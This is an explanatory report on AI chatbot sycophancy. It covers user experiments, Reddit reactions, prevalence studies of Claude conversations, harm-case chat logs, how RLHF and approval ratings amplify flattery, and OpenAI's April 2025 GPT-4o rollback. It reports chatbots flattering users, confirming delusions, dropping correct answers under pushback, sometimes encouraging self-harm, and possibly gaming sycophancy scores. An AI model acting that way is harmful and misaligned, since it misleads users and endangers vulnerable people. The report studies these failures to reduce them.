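Adopting the user's opinion made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. Twenty-six people who had used the complimentary chatbot that adopted their opinion were sceptical of it in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". The neutral version also changed its opinion to match the user's, but without the compliments it looked like a professional who had reached the same conclusion.

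This result suggests that people react more to the style of flattery than to the lack of independent judgement. If a company removed the gushing praise but kept the agreement, users might trust the chatbot more than they should.

But the experiment is too weak to establish this firmly. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. One man who had used the complimentary, adaptive version praised it for countering his arguments, which it was instructed not to do. The conclusion about trust is also indirect, since it relies on a statistical link between authenticity and trust.

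Cheng and colleagues' experiment gives it some support. They also found that agreement raised moral trust less when the chatbot's tone was warm, though that result was also borderline. Rehani and colleagues' readers likewise disliked fawning more than agreement. But in Naveed and Fain's study, people did not rate the strongly sycophantic chatbot reliably lower than the default one, so very strong flattery doesn't always put people off.

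Agreement probably wins less trust when users can check the facts. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment in which 100 people used a language model for a task. Some got answers that matched their beliefs but were factually wrong. They relied on the model only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. Users rarely notice flattery in a biased opinion about a friend or a policy, which is harder to check than a factual answer.

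Flattery can work even when people notice it. The people in Fogg and Nass's experiment knew that the praise was meaningless and still felt better. Rehani and colleagues cite a 2010 marketing study by Chan and Sengupta in which even obviously insincere flattery made a good impression. Both studies concern how people feel about the flatterer and themselves, so they don't show that people rely on advice from a source they know to be insincere.

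### What users say when they notice

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied people who had noticed chatbots being sycophantic. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. Because many users don't know the word "sycophancy", the researchers searched for 73 related terms.

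The researchers estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 10.0% expressed positive ones. They counted words from prepared lists, a method that can easily misclassify sarcasm. People who post about flattery are also unlikely to be typical users, so the figures don't show what share of users like it.

Many complaints were about the time wasted reading that a question was brilliant before getting an answer. Others described more serious problems. One person with health anxiety said that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request without questioning whether the statistics would help. Another believed a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it, and lost all motivation after learning that ChatGPT praised everyone.

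Some users detected flattery by noticing the same compliments again and again, or by comparing the answer with another chatbot's. Others asked the same question from a different angle and saw the chatbot reverse its position. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up business deliberately proposed bad ideas, and it supported them all. By Bayes' rule, a chatbot's praise is weak evidence that an idea is good if the chatbot also praises bad ideas.

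Many also believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. If this belief spreads, users may come to treat a chatbot's compliments like a salesperson's, and the research suggesting that people see no strategy behind AI praise could soon be out of date.

People who defended ChatGPT mostly described it as a source of comfort. Those coping with trauma, loneliness or low self-esteem said its validation had helped them, and some said it had saved their lives. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement.

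The comparison supports only part of what ChatGPT does. A therapist can accept a client completely and still doubt that cutting off their family is a good idea. One reply that users praised told someone that seeking help had taken courage, which may well be true and doesn't endorse a bad decision. Much of what these users valued was warmth and validation of their feelings, which a chatbot can provide without being sycophantic.

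Some users ignored the flattery. One had learned to skip every compliment and start reading where the real answer began. This saves time, but it removes only the most obvious flattery. If the chatbot has also left out an objection or agreed too readily, the rest of the answer will still be biased, and it may look more trustworthy without the compliments.

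## How often do chatbots flatter in real conversations, and how do users rate it?

Complaints on Reddit show that some users notice flattery, but not how common it is. Chatbot companies have the conversation records needed to measure this, and two studies of Claude give the most detailed figures. Anthropic's guidance study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could seriously mislead people or take over their decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave conversations with this risk a thumbs-up more often than usual.

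### How software reads private chats

Nobody could read a million private chats, and most users would not want anyone to try. Companies therefore have language models read them instead. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's analysis tool, Clio, on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The work had four stages:

1. A small, fast model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
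2. A stronger model read the rest and graded each problem as absent, mild, moderate or severe.
3. The same model described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster without quoting anyone word for word.

Each stage can introduce errors. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem and missed the rest. In the second, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it accepts a "moderate" grade for a mild case, which would then be counted in the many published results that combine moderate and severe cases. The researchers also noticed that cluster summaries did not always match the conversations they summarized.

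Rare problems are especially hard to count. Suppose 760 out of a million conversations are severe. A classifier that finds all 760 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will add about 1,000 false alarms, so most of its flags will be wrong.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues studied chats from users who reported psychological harm. A model labelled 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers checked them all and confirmed only 82.

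### Flattery in requests for guidance

Anthropic drew the roughly 38,000 conversations in its guidance study from a random sample of a million in March and April 2026. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Claude's replies by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

| Guidance conversations | Share with sycophancy |
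|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Only 12% of these conversations were about relationships, but judging by the percentages, those made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

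Spirituality had the highest rate of flattery but fewer cases. Spiritual beliefs are hard to check, so the classifier may also have been less accurate at distinguishing respect for a belief from flattery.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the high rate of flattery in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude has only the user's side of the story. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and thinks this makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral in these conditions.

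Claude's sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships was 16 percentage points above its overall rate, and more frequent pushback can explain very little of that gap. The overall figures suggest that pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by 9 points, so an extra 6 points of pushback would add only about half a point. One-sided accounts, or something else about relationships, must therefore matter more, unless Claude gives in to pushback far more easily on this topic than on others.

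The comparison between 18% and 9% also needs care, because one of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged. This gave conversations with pushback an additional way to count as sycophantic. They may also have been longer or more heated. Still, Naveed and Fain's tests with simulated users showed that objections alone can make a model abandon a correct answer, so some of the difference is probably real.

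The evidence that one-sided accounts lead chatbots to flatter is mostly descriptive. Almost everyone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gives only one side, so there are few balanced accounts to compare. The explanation is still plausible, because the chatbot gets every detail from someone who wants to be in the right.

### Conversations that could mislead people

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment potential, a broader problem than flattery. A conversation has this potential if it could lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The researchers measured only the potential because they could rarely tell from a chat what someone valued or what they did afterwards.

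| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right and wrong |
| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to the chatbot |

The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day.

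Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use. A chatbot's average rate can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher among people who use it for personal problems.

These figures are consistent with the 9% in Anthropic's guidance study. In Sharma and colleagues' grading guide, a reply that is sycophantic or fails to correct a minor error counts as mild. Most everyday flattery would probably be graded mild, so it would not appear in the severe or moderate figures.

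Sycophancy was nonetheless the main way conversations could distort beliefs. Claude more often validated something the user already believed than invented a falsehood. The next most common problem was false precision, where it gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. The beliefs most often at risk were about what another person thought or felt, which fits the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. The ranking comes from a model that read 132 cluster descriptions covering 7,200 conversations, so the order is more reliable than exact shares would be.

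In some of the severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated ordinary events such as technical faults as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". Most conversations that could distort beliefs got worse as they went on. Users played an active part by asking for confirmation, then building larger claims based partly on Claude's agreement.

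Some chats contained signs that the potential harm had actually happened. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action that did not fit their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues also applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

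| Rated conversations | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had adopted a judgement at odds with their own values | Much lower |

A user who asks a chatbot for a message to send to a former partner and receives a confident, finished text may well press thumbs-up. If the former partner reacts badly, the user may return, say that the message never sounded like something they would write, and rate the conversation poorly. A company that collects only early ratings would count the message as a success.

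Users can lower a rating out of regret only if they discover that something went wrong. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly still held them, and the ratings they gave stayed above average. Thumbs ratings may therefore miss the most successful deceptions, because the people deceived see no reason to complain.

The contrast is partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions and judgements by looking for expressions of regret. People who regret following advice are less likely to approve of it. The low ratings do not show that most people who let a chatbot write their messages regret it. The result for value judgements may also be based on very few conversations, since the researchers found no such case in the 1.5 million from December.

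Conversations with disempowerment potential received higher ratings across topics, so the reason isn't just that people rate personal advice more generously than computer code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. People who seek confirmation may be more generous raters, or they may appreciate other things about a long, sympathetic conversation. Users also rated the whole conversation, not the particular reply that caused concern.

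In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated supportive replies higher than critical ones. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show that ordinary users outside studies also tend to approve of conversations in which excessive validation is a common problem. Training does not necessarily reward these replies, however, and an Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed no strong preference for them.

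The mix of people who press the thumbs buttons can also change. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year and increased sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people rated it to complain and personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

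### Chats from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues selected 19 users whose chats had become harmful, according to the users or their families. The users' logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the organisation had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026.

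Google's Gemini 3 Flash model labeled the messages for 28 kinds of content. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 77.9% of the messages they checked. It detected at least one marker of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another.

That total overstates flattery in the usual sense, because one of the markers was a summary of what the user had just said. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages, and they can show attention without endorsing anything. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot described the user or the conversation as having grand importance, which is a clearer sign of sycophancy. For example, one chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions of dollars.

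Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages like these. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply absorbed may also have prompted more of them. How long people keep talking is a poor measure of benefit, since these people kept writing in conversations that they or their families later described as harmful.

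The chatbots' replies were also unreliable in a crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but in 9.9% they encouraged or assisted it. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The logs cannot show how often chatbots cause such harm or whether less flattery would have prevented it. The researchers selected people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people with similar beliefs whose chatbots had disagreed with them.

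### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, reports that sycophancy in live traffic was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, so the 69% figure could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

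The comparison came from early A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time, so it is better evidence of a change between models than comparing two separate periods. However, OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward while training GPT-5. If the live measurement relied on a similar scoring method, the model may partly have learned to score well on it.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these users would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, and the percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT flattered them.

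*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports laboratory tests that used two weeks of conversation history from 38 people, which makes them closer to everyday use than tests with isolated questions. Giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user increased its overly affirmative replies by 45%. Tests that begin with an empty conversation may therefore underestimate flattery in products that remember their users.

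### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of sycophancy range from a fraction of a percent to more than half, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Guidance conversations with sycophancy | 9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Moore and colleagues | Chatbot messages with any marker of sycophancy, among users who reported harm | More than 70% or 80% |
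| Cheng and colleagues | Explicit verdicts that approved of the user's action, on advice requests | About 87% |

The gap between 87% and 9% doesn't show that Claude flatters less than other chatbots. The 87% includes deserved approval, while Anthropic's classifier was meant to count only excessive agreement or praise, and its results weren't compared with human answers. The two studies also used different models and questions.

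Laboratory results vary widely even under a single definition. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found that the share of topics on which they reversed their stance ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B. More capable models generally reversed their stance less often. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier work in which sycophancy also depended on the user's language and on whether a prompt used "I believe" or "they believe".

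*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an automated audit that scored sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, a small improvement on Opus 5's 1.77. These scores aren't rates, so they can't be converted into a percentage of conversations.

Both large studies of Claude used Anthropic's own models to grade the conversations. A Claude model that writes flattering replies may also fail to mark such replies as flattery when it grades them. Anthropic also has an interest in good results, although it published several unfavorable ones, including the finding about thumbs ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private, but Sharma and colleagues have released their grading instructions, which other companies could use to publish comparable figures for their own chatbots.

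An OpenAI method could supply some of the missing alternative answers. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It used the results to predict how often the model would produce banned content, such as harassment. The same method could compare how often two models flatter the same people in the same situations. It would not show how those people would have rated the new reply or what they would have done next, because they never saw that reply.

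## Does training on approval make a chatbot flatter its users?

Training on approval can make a chatbot flatter people more, but it doesn't always, and it is rarely the only cause. If people favour agreeable answers even slightly, training can give the chatbot a strong habit of agreeing. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 is probably an example. However, three openly documented models already showed most of their flattery before their developers trained them on preferences, and an Anthropic reward model did little to increase or reduce flattery.

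### From votes to rewards

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Once a model has learned to continue text (pre-training), they train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). Many go on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data.
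2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score, called its reward.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody has to rate the new answers in the third step, so a limited number of human choices can guide a great deal of training, and any bias in those choices can affect just as much of it.

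For the second step, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The chance that answer A wins against answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and rises towards 100% as A's reward increases relative to B's.

In the third step, developers want high rewards without letting the chatbot drift too far from the original model. A number called β sets the strength of the pull towards the original. If training works perfectly, the result is:

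new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A small β means a weak pull, so rewards change the chatbot more.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that agreeable answers win 55% of comparisons with candid ones. By the first formula, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that flattered users half the time before training would go from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 7.4 to 1, which means flattering them about 88% of the time.

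The table shows the same calculation, with the same 55% preference, for other starting points and other values of β.

| Flattery before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Raters in this example prefer the candid answer 45% of the time, but a strongly trained chatbot almost never gives it. Because raters choose the flattering answer slightly more often, the reward model consistently scores it slightly higher, and training pushes the chatbot toward the higher score on every request. A model that rarely flatters before this training is safer, because there is less flattery to amplify.

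### When training amplifies flattery

The example assumes that all agreeable answers earn the same reward, which is unrealistic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition for requests in which the user holds a false belief. Take every answer the original model might give and calculate exp(reward ÷ β) for each. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of this number is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. (In their paper, β stands for the inverse, so a larger β there means stronger training.)

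When training is gentle, this amounts to comparing the average reward of each group. When it is strong, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections then average 0.5, so gentle training (β = 10) raises agreement from 50% to 51%. Stronger training (β = 1) cuts it to about 15%, because the chatbot learns to give the corrections that score 5. A few very persuasive flattering answers could instead increase agreement.

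Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward either. If 90% of agreeable answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time, agreeable answers win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average reward is still about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, so gentle training would reduce flattery even though raters usually chose it. Developers therefore need to examine the rewards themselves rather than rely on the overall vote.

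These results assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate.

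Three openly available reward models then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest. The split was similar for all three models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. A larger N means more answers to pick from, so the reward model's scores have more influence on the result. As the theory had predicted, increasing N led to more flattery on questions where agreement had scored higher and less on the others. A related model trained with reinforcement learning also flattered users more than its earlier version, though the researchers compared only one such pair.

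Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that an encouraging style may explain part of the gap in rewards. They told the model to support the user in one set of replies and to check the facts in the other, and these instructions can change the tone as well as the verdict. They did not control for the length of the replies or how positive they sounded.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example it would be 0.20, which cancels the gap exactly. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase.

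Nobody has yet trained a chatbot with this minimal penalty to see what else changes, though the researchers cite a 2024 study in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs software that can detect when the chatbot is agreeing and when the user is wrong. This is feasible for a question about muscle but much harder for a quarrel between friends. The method also only prevents flattery from increasing, so a model that flattered users half the time before training would still do so afterwards.

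### What raters reward

The claim that human ratings encourage sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Others had suspected it, but this team, most of them at Anthropic, looked for evidence in data on which answers people preferred. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each quality affected people's choices.

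Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was small, since no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size is close to the 55% preference in the worked example, which shows that a modest preference can matter. Raters also favored truthful answers.

The team also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects higher scores for fuller answers as well as for agreement.

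Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else and could not look up the facts, so when they preferred a false answer, it must have been because it convinced them rather than because it flattered them. This suggests that approval can also reward sycophancy because raters can't always tell that the user is wrong.

The effects on actual training were mixed. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give biased feedback on arguments the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

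In a later study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They had a model grade answers in three sets of human preference data, then subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. A positive number means that people leaned towards agreement.

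| Preference data | Who chose | All claims, in points | False claims about morals or relationships, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, asked to choose as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a project on differing values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall, and in all three sets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference came from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement with false claims about morals or relationships, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement.

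Shapira and colleagues suspect that preference data is more biased when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe a misconception that the question contains. The 23.4 points fit this idea, but HH-RLHF had the larger bias overall, and the three projects differed in many other ways. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should be among the more biased sources, since they come from the person who asked.

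Raters may also be rewarding kindness. In 1,404 requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if a model sees many examples where the preferred answer is right to agree with the user, it may come to associate agreement in general with reward.

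### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

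According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

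This can happen even if no single signal changes. Suppose, for illustration, that candid answers score 0.2 higher than agreeable ones on the main signal and 0.3 lower on thumbs ratings, and that the total reward is a weighted average of the two. If thumbs ratings have a quarter of the weight, candid answers lead by 0.075. If they have half the weight, agreeable answers lead by 0.05. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that flattered users half the time before training would do so about 32% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

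OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem partly because none of them measured sycophancy. The results of its general behaviour tests were mostly good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was checking the model with much the same kind of approval that it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test.

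A few expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

OpenAI's account is fairly credible, because the company had little reason to invent a story in which its own tests failed. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The episode is good evidence that a company can accidentally make a chatbot more sycophantic while its approval figures look good, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from thumbs ratings.

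### A reward model with little effect

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes a test at Anthropic that found no similar push towards harmful agreement in a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which, for example, a user wants a claim confirmed or asks what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to lead to a disempowering reply, one that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

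Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each conversation, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one from increasingly large groups of them. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selections should have risen as the groups grew, but it barely changed. Thumbs ratings alone would suggest a much stronger preference for such replies, since Claude's users approved of conversations with this kind of risk more often than usual.

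The result is only partly reassuring, because a reward model that protected users would have made disempowering replies rarer. This one didn't reliably choose better replies, even though they were often available. An average that shows no change may also hide opposite effects, like those Shapira and colleagues found when they separated questions where the reward favoured agreement from the rest.

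The test does not reliably detect small effects, because another Claude model graded the replies and sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. The test also measured something broader than flattery. If a user asks Claude to make a moral decision for them, a direct answer can count as disempowering even if it is unwelcome.

### Flattery from earlier stages of training

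Preference training can't have caused flattery that a model showed before that training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after pushback, how often it matched the user's stated opinion, and how often it showed several kinds of social sycophancy.

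The table shows each model's score just before and just after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Matches the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After pre-training alone, the models matched the user's opinion about 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. Social sycophancy mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate good replies.

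To find out why, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing. They then measured how strongly different training texts produced that pattern. For every model, the four collections of text that produced it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. These texts often described invented characters and used cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may reflect a pleasant tone as well as agreement.

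Human preferences may still explain some of the sycophancy. By the same measure, the answers that raters preferred were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected, in all three models' data. Larger chatbots that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A small model that copies their replies may pick up habits those chatbots learned from human approval. The researchers can't check this because the larger chatbots' developers keep their training methods secret.

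This study is compatible with the theory of amplification. Amplification depends on how strongly people prefer agreement, how hard a developer trains on that preference, and how the model already behaves. In these three models the combined effect was usually small or negative, but a company that gives more weight to approval could get a different result.

### Written principles and AI graders

Companies now train chatbots on much more than human votes. OpenAI's reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. Human feedback is still central, according to Sharma and colleagues. But developers also create training examples from written principles, and AI models can grade answers in place of people.

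An AI grader can reward flattery if it follows instructions that sound kind, even though it has no personal disputes that call for support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate" users' views. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

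The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and, separately, on rules that favoured the opposite value. They tested every version on messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. On average, the versions trained on the kind-sounding rules wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposing rules and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral grader.

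The difference was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The largest gap, 6.0 points, was for supportiveness. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that careless grading rules can teach flattery, but it doesn't measure how often companies write such rules.

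Rewarding only answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems, doesn't fully prevent flattery either. OLMo 3 went through a stage like this after its preference training, and the rate at which it matched users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, its largest increase on that test. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase, but a reward for correct maths doesn't directly discourage a model from agreeing with users about politics or philosophy.

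The same methods can also reduce flattery if developers measure and penalise it, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5. Current training still carries the risk, but the size of that risk depends on developers' choices, including how much weight they give to users' approval and how they word their grading rules.

### Leaderboards and engagement targets

Even a company that never trains on users' votes may care about them, because public leaderboards rank chatbots by blind votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rankings influence which model people use, how much publicity a company gets and how much money it raises. Most of the rankings use the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, so a chatbot's place on a leaderboard is in effect a reward for the whole model.

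Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, analysed how tone affects its votes and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it adjusted the rankings for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

An enthusiastic answer can still disagree with the user, so these figures don't measure sycophancy. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Better models may also happen to write more cheerfully, so tone may not explain all of those votes. The analysis is stronger evidence that voters reward style than that they reward sycophancy, which fits the finding from compar:IA that the same text wins more votes when it streams.

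Companies can also use a leaderboard to choose between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies privately testing models on Chatbot Arena and publishing only selected scores. A company that releases whichever version gets the most votes is doing best-of-N sampling with whole chatbots. If voters favour flattery, choosing this way would select for flattery even without any training on the votes.

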